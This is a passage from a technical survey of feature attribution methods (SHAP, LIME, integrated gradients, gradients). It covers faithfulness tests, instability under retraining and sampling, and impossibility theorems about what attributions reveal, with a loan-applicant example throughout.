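Fourteen participants said they ran into disagreements in their own work. Seven settled these by rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, and five had no clear way to settle them. These twelve make up the paper's headline figure of 86%. The other two said they would measure how faithful each explanation was to the model.

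### Can a faithfulness score pick the winner?

Most faithfulness tests work like the deletion test for images, so their results depend on what replaces a removed feature. For x₁² + 5x₂ at (3, 3), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 9 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 15, so the test favours integrated gradients. Lowering each feature by 0.1 instead reduces the output by 0.59 for x₁ and 0.50 for x₂, so the test favours the plain gradient.

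Han and colleagues found the same reversal on real data, using a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient times the input did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A test like this also changes inputs within a particular neighbourhood, so methods that use the same neighbourhood score better. The same problem arises with language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests attributions on six of them, warns that results depend on whether the tester masks words or replaces them.

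One way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to remove the top features from the training data as well and retrain the model. If accuracy barely falls, the features supposedly didn't matter. Sara Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in 2019. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), the benchmark showed that many popular methods were no better than random, and that the ranking of methods varied by dataset. But retraining produces a different model. If two features are always equal and the original model uses only x₁, a model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so x₁ would score as unimportant on the benchmark.

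Koenen and Wright cite several studies in which faithfulness measures contradict each other and seem to capture different things. Some measures also fail to separate methods known to differ. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each method's attributions into one curve per feature and tests how well the curves work as a predictor. In one test, SHAP scored 0.814 and its conditional version scored 0.813, although the two can credit quite different features. The score may still be useful for comparing how well explanations summarize a model overall, which is closer to its purpose.

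I think people can use a faithfulness score to choose between methods once they specify which input change they care about. If Ana wants to know what would happen if she paid off a tenth of her debt, a test that makes changes of that size is relevant to her. Without a question like this, choosing the test effectively decides which method scores best.

### Averaging methods, or training them to agree

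One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study proposed combining the two explanations. The scores are hard to average because a gradient is a change in output per unit of the feature, while a Shapley value is a change in output. Averaging the ranks avoids this problem but can lose useful information. For x₁² + 5x₂ at (3, 3), the plain gradient ranks x₁ first because the output is more sensitive to it at that point, and integrated gradients ranks x₂ first because it contributed more in total. The averaged ranks are tied, so they don't show either difference.

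The result of a majority vote depends on which methods are included. Among the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the vote is two to one for x₁. Replacing SmoothGrad with Kernel SHAP makes it two to one for x₂. Methods with similar neighbourhoods are not independent, so including more of them adds little evidence. Averaging makes more sense for repeated runs of a single method that relies on random sampling, because the differences between those runs are noise.

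*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model, adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective so that developers can control how much disagreement to allow. According to Han and colleagues' account, a model can achieve this by becoming closer to linear over the neighbourhoods that the chosen methods use. That could be a good trade-off for a bank that values simple explanations and has not yet deployed a model. But it doesn't help explain decisions that an existing model has already made, and once developers have trained for agreement, that agreement is no longer much evidence that the explanations are correct.

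### Agreement is not correctness

*XALIGN* (2026) defends agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. It compares two SHAP algorithms and LIME on weather and credit data, and finds that they sometimes assign opposite signs to the same range of a feature's values. It advises analysts to investigate such ranges before they act on a prediction. This is sensible because disagreement can point to interactions, sparse data or an unstable model. But analysts should first match the methods' settings, since disagreement caused by different baselines is weak evidence that the model is unstable.

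Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to 27 equally good models of wine quality. LIME named the same top feature for every model and almost every wine. According to the paper, this shows only that the explanations didn't diverge, not that they are correct, because LIME's simple linear fits tend to settle on one dominant feature. SHAP's explanations reflected more of the variation between the models.

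Methods can also agree because they share an axiom. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, so with the same baseline they give identical attributions for the applicant whose bank ignores income above 1 unit, and they can mislead her in the same way.

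## Does an explanation survive a small change in the input or a retraining of the model?

Suppose Ana's bank settles on one method and one baseline, but Ana then reapplies with a slightly higher income, or the bank retrains its model on newer data. If the main reason given for refusing her changes each time, she can't use it to plan.

### Advice that has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that recourse and robustness, both of which people want from an explanation, can conflict. Recourse is a change to the input that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Suppose a user can move the input by at most a distance δ and wants the output to rise by at least τ. A method is "recourse sensitive" if, whenever some reachable input achieves this, its scores, read as a direction, point towards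 such an input. If no such input exists, any scores are allowed. Robustness requires the scores to be a continuous function of the input, so that they never jump.

The theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, apart from trivial cases where the user always or never succeeds. For each such goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

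The paper's running example came from van Erven's trouble getting a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Software accepts a portrait only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be the background's brightness minus the person's, and let the model return x². A user can change x by up to 1 and needs the output to rise by 0.5. Either a darker or a lighter background achieves this when x is between −0.25 and 0.25, but only a darker one works below that range and only a lighter one above it.

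The score must therefore be negative at −0.3 and positive at 0.3. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero means the user should change nothing, even though a change would help at every point between −0.3 and 0.3.

With two features, a small change in the input can reverse the advice. Suppose a model rejects every applicant whose features fall inside a circle, and the explanation points to the nearest point on the circle. Two applicants on directly opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are.

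The theorem covers every rule that turns an input into a list of numbers, so it applies to SHAP even if SHAP's scores were never meant as directions. If Ana's scores vary continuously, so does any direction she calculates from them with a continuous formula, and for some models that direction will fail. That the scores aren't meant as directions is still a good objection to the paper's examples of SHAP and integrated gradients failing to give recourse. Ana's income scored −0.12 because it was low compared with the average, and following that score as a direction would mean trying to earn less.

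The conflict doesn't arise when the accepted inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. Each rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, and the change needed to reach it varies continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a squared feature can make the region non-convex.

For other models, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse over robustness. They also suggest explaining decisions with more abstract features, such as contrast for the photo, or returning a set of attributions. As x rises, the set for the photo would go from "darker" to "darker or lighter" to "lighter". It still changes at two points, but each change keeps some of the previous advice. A set is harder to display than a single list, but it is more accurate when the user has two options.

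### How far can the scores move?

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, limit how much scores can change between two inputs x and y. For Shapley values with a single baseline or the marginal value function, the limit is

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − y‖

Here φ is the list of scores, d is the number of features, and L is the most the model's output can change per unit of distance. If L is 0.1 for Ana's three-feature model, an applicant at a distance of 0.1 from her gets scores within about 0.035 of hers. For a picture with 10,000 pixels, 2√d is 200, so the guarantee is much weaker.

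Conditional scores have a looser limit, which replaces L with L + 2BM. B is the largest possible size of the output, and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes as the known ones change. M is zero when the features are independent. It can be very large when one feature is nearly a combination of the others, because a small change in Ana's income may then imply a quite different debt.

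Gradients are stable only if the model's slope changes slowly, and limiting the model's steepness doesn't guarantee this. Integrated gradients can also be unstable when steepness is limited. For the bank that caps loans at the value of the collateral, a small rise in income could cut income's integrated-gradients score to zero while barely changing its Shapley value. Fokkema and colleagues describe integrated gradients as always continuous, which is true for smooth models but not for this bank's.

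Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative because the limits are for the worst case over all inputs, but their experiments show the same trend. When they trained networks on wine and handwritten-digit data with a penalty on large weights, which tends to reduce steepness, the Shapley values became less sensitive to changes in the input.

This kind of stability can prevent attributions from giving recourse. The model in Fokkema and colleagues' proof has limited steepness, so its marginal Shapley values are continuous and must therefore fail to give recourse for at least one input.

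### Noise from sampling

SHAP scores can also change when the model and the input stay the same. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, so general-purpose SHAP software usually tries only some of them. It also fills in missing features from a sample of past records, often about 100.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same software twice on one applicant from the German Credit data, using the same trained model. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. The second ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. The two lists shared no features, even though the model predicted refusal with high confidence.

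In a linear model, this noise comes from the average of the sampled records, because each marginal score depends on how far the applicant's value is from that average. The average is typically off by about 10% of the feature's standard deviation with 100 records, and by about 3% with 1,000. Features whose scores differ by less than the resulting error can easily swap places in the ranking.

If an analyst means to compare Ana with all past applicants, the difference between explanations from different samples of 100 is sampling error, and a larger sample reduces it. One could argue that each sample is a different baseline and so gives a different, equally valid explanation, but this analyst has no reason to care about the particular 100 applicants that the software drew.

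Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to replace the records with a few cluster averages. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree more, but the scores could differ sharply from those computed with the full data. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

Whether an explanation counts as stable also depends on how the analyst measures change. If two features score 0.051 and 0.050 in one run and swap scores in the next, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores is only 0.0014, but Ana's top reason is different.

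### Same decisions, different reasons

Retraining changes the model itself, even when the new model makes the same decisions. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients everywhere except near the boundary between labels. To build the second classifier from the first, they start with any bounded, continuous and piecewise smooth function. They add a constant that makes the function positive in each region where the first classifier's label is yes, and subtract a constant that makes it negative in each region where the label is no. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradients, so the second classifier has the first one's labels and the arbitrary function's gradients.

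The two classifiers still differ in how strongly they favour each label, so the theorem doesn't apply to models whose numerical outputs match. But large differences between explanations also occur in practice. On the German Credit dataset, networks with similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important features on average.

The effect of retraining depends on the choice of value function. Lin and colleagues show that the Shapley values of two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the models' outputs. That largest difference is taken over only realistic inputs for conditional scores, but includes impossible inputs for marginal scores. A model that takes income from the application form and one that takes it from the payslip get identical conditional scores if the two documents always match. Conditional scores have a stronger guarantee than marginal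 scores against changes in the model, but a weaker one against changes in the input.

### Three properties that no ranking can combine

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this instability into a theorem about rankings. They rank features by importance over a whole dataset, for example by the average size of their SHAP scores. They consider three properties:

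- Faithful: if a model scores one feature higher than another, the ranking puts it higher too.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for all equally good models.
- Total: the ranking orders every pair of features. (Caraker and colleagues call this "complete", but it has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

Suppose two equally good models score income and debt in opposite orders. A total ranking has to put one feature first, and a stable ranking has to put the same feature first for both models. Whichever feature that is, the ranking is not faithful to the model that scores the other feature higher. So no ranking can be total, stable and faithful to both models.

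The proof is short and depends mainly on the assumption that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that if two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping these inputs in a model that favours the first feature gives an equally accurate model that favours the second.

This argument doesn't use correlation, although the paper presents the result as one about correlated features. Correlation matters because a model can rely on either of two features that carry the same information and lose little accuracy. But correlation alone doesn't make the order of the features unstable. In loan records from LendingClub, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and their order was stable.

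Caraker and colleagues also prove that conditional scores don't avoid the conflict if two features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. This result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' guarantee, because retrained models seldom have exactly the same outputs, and a small difference in outputs can reorder features with nearly equal scores.

The paper's quantitative predictions rest on two assumptions that the three-way conflict does not require. In gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees added one at a time, the paper's formula predicts that the first feature chosen from a correlated group scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the others, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, this ratio is 5.3. The formula assumes that the first feature absorbs all the signal it shares with the others and that scores are proportional to how often trees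 use a feature. In the paper's own simulations, the ratio of how often the trees used the features ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the trees' depth.

### How often do rankings change?

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosting models on measurements of breast tumours. Two features describing the perimeter and area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of the 435 feature pairs flipping more than 10% of the time across 20 retrained networks.

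Sampling noise explains little of this. When Caraker and colleagues kept the same network and redrew only the background records, 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 records and 4% with 200. But these scores are averages over many patients, which removes some of the noise, and the dataset has only 569 cases. Hwang and colleagues, who studied individual predictions, found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than sampling on small datasets, while sampling caused more on datasets of about 45,000 records.

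Caraker and colleagues then trained 20 gradient-boosting models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if it had at least one pair of features, with a correlation above 0.5, whose less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. By this test, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

The paper's introduction says that the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure this. It counted a dataset if even one pair of features was unstable, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking.

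The paper also calls 68% a conservative estimate, because an unstable pair can go undetected in a sample of 20 models. But a dataset with many pairs can cross the threshold by chance. If the less common order of a pair has a true frequency of 5%, the pair has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If 30 such pairs were independent, the chance of at least one being counted would be 90%. The survey therefore shows that some reordering is common, but not how often it affects the features people read about.

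Fixing the random seed keeps feature rankings stable only while the training data stay the same. When Caraker and colleagues made every tree use all the rows and columns, models trained with 50 different seeds gave identical rankings. The rankings became unstable again when the models were trained on different 80% samples of the data.

### From a whole dataset to one applicant

Ana needs an explanation of her own refusal, not a ranking of features for all the bank's customers. The theorem's proof also works for one applicant if two equally good models order her features differently. Swapping income and debt in the model doesn't guarantee such a pair of models, because it also swaps Ana's values for them. Her scores are sure to trade places only if the two values are equal.

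Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single inputs are at least as unstable, on average, as feature rankings for the whole dataset. They show that when retraining is independent of the choice of input, the variance between models of a feature's average score over a dataset is no greater than the average variance of its individual scores. To extend this result to changes in feature order, they assume that averaging leaves the gap between two features' scores unchanged.

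That assumption can fail badly. Suppose income scores 0.20 and debt 0.05 for half the applicants, and the scores are swapped for the other half. Both features then average 0.125, so a tiny change from retraining can reverse their overall ranking. But each applicant's two scores differ by 0.15, so changing either by 0.01 would not change anyone's top reason.

So researchers have to measure the instability of individual explanations directly. Caraker and colleagues simulated the reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit. In one simulation, 20% of the reasons changed between retrained models when the correlation between features was 0.3. None changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% changed at 0.9. They say the dip occurred because the gap in importance outweighed the noise at moderate correlations, but this doesn't explain why it didn't at 0.3.

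A second simulation gave a very different result at a correlation of 0.7. It used 10,000 applications with five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. Among the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% had a top reason that depended on which of 25 models the lender used. The result may differ from the first simulation's because any of five closely related features could rank first. A lender can't judge the stability of its reasons from the correlation alone.

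### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models, averaging their feature scores and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. The resulting ranking is more stable, but it doesn't order every pair of features.

The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. Let Δ be the true gap between two features' average scores, and let σ be the standard deviation of the gap from one retrained model to another. Averaging M models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√M. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the average puts the features in the right order 95% of the time when Δ is 1.645 times that size, which gives

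M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

If the gap is a third of its standard deviation, 25 models are enough. On simulated data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate for correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%.

For the perimeter and area of cell nuclei, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula requires about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still had a flip rate of 30%. The paper reports a flip rate of zero for averages over 50, but it had only 50 models to draw from, so this result is weak evidence of what another 50 would give.

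If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Their averages approach the same value, but either feature is equally likely to be slightly ahead. Declaring a tie keeps the report stable, and Caraker and colleagues suggest doing so when the average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. A lender could then report income and debt as joint main reasons.

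### Should different models get different explanations?

But two models that work differently arguably ought to get different explanations. If one model uses the income from the form and the other uses the income from the payslip, identical scores would hide a real difference. Researchers test explanations by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, on the view that the scores should change when the model does. In Lin and colleagues' version of this test on wine data, Shapley values changed faster than integrated gradients, which counts in favour of Shapley values.

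The reply also points to a problem with averaging scores across models. If the bank used one model to refuse Ana, the other 24 played no part in the decision, and their average scores could give weight to a feature that the bank's model doesn't use. Caraker and colleagues largely accept this. They say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values for each model, and they distinguish explaining one model from explaining what models of that kind tend to learn. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend using that model's own scores with a warning about instability.

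The reply is convincing for an engineer who wants to know what one model does. It is less helpful to Ana if the bank retrains its model every month. She might spend that month paying off debt because of an explanation that was accurate for the old model, then learn that the new one relies mostly on income. The reply also doesn't justify differences caused by sampling noise, where neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

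A bank could avoid much of the conflict by making its decisions with the average of several models. By linearity, the averaged model's Shapley values are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values, if they all use the same baseline. Ana's averaged scores would then be the exact Shapley values for the model that refused her, and they should change less at the next retraining. The same reasoning doesn't apply to rankings by average absolute score, because the absolute value isn't linear.

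Black and colleagues tested a related approach in which several networks vote on each decision. On average, combining networks doubled the agreement between explanations on key measures. In their selective version, the system declines to decide when the vote is too close. With ten networks, this happened in 1% to 5% of cases on most datasets. The bank would have to train and run every model in the group, and someone would have to decide the cases that the system declined.

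## What can one attribution reveal about how the model behaves?

Suppose Ana's bank keeps one model, one method and one baseline, and computes every score exactly. Ana then has a single list of scores, but she may still want to know what she can conclude from it about the model, such as whether a little more income would raise her chances.

### Two models with the same score

The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² each have one feature, and both return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Completeness requires a model's attributions to sum to the difference between these two outputs, so SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method give the feature a score of 1 in both models.

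Raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of f to 1.1 but lowers the output of g to 0.88, because g peaks at 1.125 when x = 0.75 and then falls. The score covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so it can't show that g is decreasing by the end of that range. Someone who reads the score as "more of this feature gives a higher output" will therefore be wrong about g near this input.

Adding features doesn't make an attribution reveal more about how the model behaves. Suppose the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. By linearity, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. By completeness, that score is the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. The models f(x₁) + x₂ and g(x₁) + x₂ therefore get identical lists of scores if f and g change by the same amount between the baseline and the input.

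### Reading scores as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. They first posted the paper in 2022, and it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They ask what a user can infer about local behaviour, meaning how the output changes when one feature moves within a stated range around its present value. They treat the inference as a hypothesis test, and two tasks serve as their main examples:

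- Recourse: does the output rise or fall as the feature increases through the range?
- Spurious features: does the output vary with the feature in the range, or is it flat? An engineer might ask this about a watermark that an image classifier should ignore.

The user sees the scores but not the model, and uses some rule to draw a conclusion from them. The rule can be arbitrarily complicated and partly random. In the spurious-feature task, sensitivity is the lowest probability, across models with an effect, that the rule reports one. Specificity is the lowest probability, across models without an effect, that the rule reports none. A perfect rule has 1 for both. A rule that ignores the scores and reports an effect 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores, which Bilodeau and colleagues call random guessing.

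Their main theorem is that no rule can have a sum above 1 when the method is complete and linear. They need linearity only for models without interactions, a weaker assumption than the axiom in Shapley's theorem.

The theorem assumes that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which common neural networks can represent, and that the baseline extends outside the range the user asks about. If the range covered everything from the baseline to the input, and the model only rose or only fell within it, the sign of the score would show which.

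The proof builds models that combine any local behaviour with any score. With a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and a range from 0.9 to 1.1, one can draw whatever line one likes inside the range and then join its left end to any chosen output at 0:

| Behaviour from 0.9 to 1.1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises with slope 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| falls with slope −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
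| rises with slope 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| rises with slope 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top three models all have a score of 1, so any rule has to treat them alike. Suppose a rule returns "rises" with probability 0.7 when the score is 1. It is right about the rising model 70% of the time and about the falling model 30% of the time. Changing the 0.7 raises one figure and lowers the other. The flat model and the bottom one create the same problem in the spurious-feature task, because a feature with no local effect gets a score of 1 and a feature with a strong local effect gets 0.

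### What the theorem covers

Integrated gradients and SHAP with the marginal value function both satisfy completeness and linearity, so the two properties can coexist. Some readers have concluded otherwise from the word "impossibility" in the title, but the theorem is about what users can infer from scores that have both properties. The three-way conflict of Caraker and colleagues is a different kind of result, in which no ranking can have all three properties at once.

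The theorem does not depend on the model being complex. No model in the table has more than two linear pieces, and f has only one. The failure comes from what happens outside the range, where a single bend is enough to cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves emphasize that for every model a rule gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper about networks that group features and attribute their own outputs to the groups, wrongly summarizes the theorem as a result about complex functions, in which a linear explanation unsurprisingly fails to capture a model with many linear pieces.

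The theorem does not settle the case of conditional SHAP with dependent features. There, conditional scores spread credit across the dependent features even in a model without interactions, so conditional SHAP lacks the form of linearity that the proof uses. When features are independent, the conditional and marginal scores are equal and the theorem applies to both. It also applies to both for a model with one feature, such as f or g.

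The theorem doesn't apply to methods that lack one of the properties, but this doesn't show that they are good, since it wouldn't apply to a method that returned random numbers either. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that ranks the internal parts of a language model by how much an output depends on them, and proves that the method is neither complete nor linear. The procedure only compares scores with one another. Adding 5 to every score would change their sum but nothing the method computes, so the sum can't equal a difference in output, as completeness requires. When the method runs on a single part, the score stays at its starting value of 0, so linearity would force every score to be 0. The scores are therefore usable only as a ranking, and whether a high rank predicts local behaviour has to be tested separately.

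The plain gradient also avoids this problem, because it isn't complete. At x = 1 it is 1 for f and −1 for g, so its sign gives the right direction for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right direction over a range whose width may depend on the model. If a smooth model has a nonzero slope at an input, the slope keeps its sign over a narrow enough range around that input.

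A user who fixes the range beforehand gets no such guarantee. Take the model −x + 0.02 sin(100x) at x = 0, where the slope is +1. The output rises, as the gradient predicts, until x is about 0.01, but by x = 0.1 it has fallen from 0 to −0.11. A user who had chosen a range of 0.1 would therefore get the wrong direction from the gradient.

### How often is the sign wrong?

We can infer little about a typical model from a result about the worst one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* therefore also analyzes a simple family of polynomials. If the baseline averages zero, the sign of the score disagrees with the local direction at least a quarter of the time on average. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so this bound doesn't rule out that the sign is somewhat useful.

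The error rate depends heavily on which models one averages over. Consider ax + bx² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and suppose that a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. The score is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b. These have opposite signs in about 10% of cases. If models came from this family, a positive score would be fairly good evidence that the output rises. Only experiments can settle whether trained networks resemble such a family.

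Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks to high accuracy on each of eight datasets, which included tables and images. At 20 inputs, they compared the behavior they inferred from the attribution scores with how the network's output responded when a feature changed. For the recourse task, they checked whether the output rose or fell, and for the spurious-feature task, whether it varied or stayed flat.

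Tests based on SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on the recourse task with a wine-quality dataset and on the spurious-feature task with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. Their accuracy was often above 50%, but they did not beat guessing that took into account how often each answer was correct. For example, if the output rises in 80% of cases, a rule that always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time without using the attribution scores.

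The experiments also included the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't apply to. For a narrow range, the gradient has an obvious advantage in the recourse task because it measures the slope that the task is about. The paper presents its comparisons as curves without summary numbers, so it is hard to tell how much the methods differ.

These experiments are stronger evidence against SHAP and integrated gradients than the theorem is, because nobody built the networks to make the scores fail. However, the experiments used only 20 inputs. The networks were also ordinary, trained without any constraint that would make local behaviour resemble behaviour further away.

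### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, in which the user says which change matters and an analyst makes that change and runs the model. If Ana wants to know how paying off a tenth of her debt would change her chances, the bank can enter the smaller debt and read off the new probability.

Answering a question about a whole range takes more queries. For the spurious-feature task, the analyst can try random values in the range and report an effect if any output differs from the original. This test never reports an effect that isn't there, but it can miss a real one. If the model's steepness is limited, the chance of a miss shrinks exponentially with the number of queries.

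A short calculation shows why. Let the feature move by up to δ either way, let L be the most that the output can change per unit of the feature, and suppose that somewhere in the range the output differs from the original by at least ε. Since the output can't jump, it must differ from the original over a stretch at least ε/L long. The range is 2δ long, so each random query hits that stretch with a probability of at least ε/(2Lδ), and n queries all miss it with a probability of at most

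(1 − ε/(2Lδ))ⁿ

With δ = 0.1, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, each random query has at least a 2.5% chance of landing on the stretch, so 182 queries have at least a 99% chance of finding the effect. If the queries are instead evenly spaced 0.005 apart, 41 are enough to guarantee that one lands on the stretch.

The 41 queries require far less computation than SHAP. With 16 features and 100 background records, computing every coalition's output takes about 6.5 million model runs, many of them on inputs that mix Ana's feature values with those of other applicants. The queries all use Ana's own record with a slightly different debt.

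Direct querying also has limits. The number of queries grows rapidly if several features can change together, since 41 values for each of five features make 116 million combinations. The analyst needs a believable value for L, the limit on steepness, because without one the queries could miss a narrow spike between them, and a large network can be very steep in places. Changing one number while holding the others fixed can create an unrealistic applicant, which was the objection to the lending experiment of Chen and colleagues. Querying also requires access to the model. An engineer at the bank has it, but Ana probably doesn't, and she may have to rely on the list of scores the bank sends her.

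### When does an explanation rule anything out?

Bilodeau and colleagues test whether attribution scores can be used to answer a chosen question. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) set a much weaker requirement for models of tabular data. They require only that an explanation rule out something about the model's other predictions that the prediction alone left possible.

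Their definition starts with a class of functions F, which represents what the user already knows about the model. Ana might know only that the bank uses a decision tree. Learning that her output is 0.55 narrows the candidates to the trees in F that return 0.55 for her. Seeing her attribution scores narrows them further, to the trees that would also give her those scores.

Ana's explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other applicants, there is a probability above zero that her scores rule out some pattern of outputs the candidate models could otherwise have given. It is uninformative if the scores never rule out any pattern on any sample of any size.

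An explanation can thus exclude some functions without being informative. Suppose the model is a tree with at most three levels of splits and the explanation is its gradient. A tree is flat between its splits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at Ana's values excludes trees that split exactly there, because their gradient is undefined at that point. But moving such a split slightly changes no one else's output in the sample, so every pattern remains possible.

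How much Ana learns from the gradient depends on what she already knows about the model. If she knows that it is linear, the output and gradient at her input together determine the whole function. If she also knows all the coefficients, the gradient adds nothing.

### SHAP on deep trees and on additive models

Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Ana's scores depend only on the average output over all applicants and the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers, such as her income combined with someone else's debt. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn applicant almost never has exactly her income, her debt or her years in the job.

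A tree can therefore give the people in the sample any pattern of outputs without changing Ana's output or scores. To build such a tree, we put each person in a tiny box that contains no input sharing a value with Ana, and give the box the chosen output. These changes shift the average slightly, so we adjust the output in some other region to restore it.

If outputs have to stay between 0 and 1, the argument only works if the average is strictly between them, as Ana's average of 0.70 is. Scores that implied an average of exactly 1 would reveal that almost everyone gets 1.

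Even in an additive model, which has no interactions and whose parts marginal SHAP recovers exactly, one attribution doesn't determine how the model treats other inputs. If the output is a function of income plus a function of debt, Ana's income score is the income function's value at her income minus that function's average. Suppose another applicant, Ben, has a different income. An analyst can raise the income function by 0.3 in a narrow interval around Ben's income that contains 0.1% of applicants, and lower it by 0.0003 everywhere else except exactly at Ana's income. Ana's scores stay the same, but Ben's output rises by 0.3. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose parts are trees of unlimited depth.

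Limiting the depth changes the result. A tree with at most K levels of splits has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can't give every person their own leaf. Suppose Ana knows that the model makes a single split on one feature, whose values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her value is 0.30 and her output is 0.55. Ben's value is 0.31, and before Ana sees her scores, his output could be anything. By completeness, Ana can calculate from her scores that the average output is 0.70. If Ben is on her side of the split, his output is also 0.55. Otherwise, the split lies between 0.30 and 0.31, and everyone above it gets the same output as Ben, which must be between 0.76 and 0.77 for the average to be 0.70.

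The general proof likewise uses a sample pattern that requires all of the tree's leaves, so the tree cannot also be adjusted to match the average implied by the scores.

The argument uses only the sum of the scores. If the bank had published its average output of 0.70 and no scores, Ana could have drawn the same conclusion about Ben. The positive result for shallow trees is therefore weak support for SHAP in particular, because it doesn't show that the division of credit among features is informative.

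The limit on depth also has to be low to be of much use. A tree with 20 levels can have over a million leaves, and a boosted model that adds up 500 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree up to 3,000 levels deep. SHAP is still informative for trees of at most that depth, but only because it rules out some pattern on some enormous sample.

When features always move together, SHAP scores can again depend on impossible inputs. Günther and colleagues divide a square into a grid and consider functions that are constant on each cell and average zero. SHAP is informative for these functions if the data cover the whole square, but uninformative if the two features are always equal, so that every data point lies on the diagonal. On a 10 by 10 grid, the scores then depend on 18 cells that contain no data. A developer can change the model's outputs in those cells so that its scores match another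 model's, without changing the output for any real applicant.

### Why the gradient passes one test and fails the other

Gradients can pass the test of Bilodeau and colleagues, but Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, for those whose slope has a fixed upper limit, and for the class of all polynomials.

The difference is that Bilodeau and colleagues, in their proposition, choose the range after the model is fixed, so they can shrink it until the slope is steady within it. Günther and colleagues draw the sample without regard to the model. However close the nearest sampled applicant is to Ana, some function in the class has the given slope at her exact values and turns before it reaches that applicant. The model −x + 0.02 sin(100x) has this kind of turn. Because the wiggles can be arbitrarily small, gradients are uninformative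 even for functions that stay very close to a straight line.

Gradients become informative if the slope can't change quickly. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the output after a step of size s differs from the straight-line prediction by at most βs²/2. For g, β is 4 and the slope at 1 is −1. A step of 0.1 upwards should lower the output by 0.1, give or take 0.02, and the actual drop is 0.12. The direction of the change is certain for any step smaller than 0.5.

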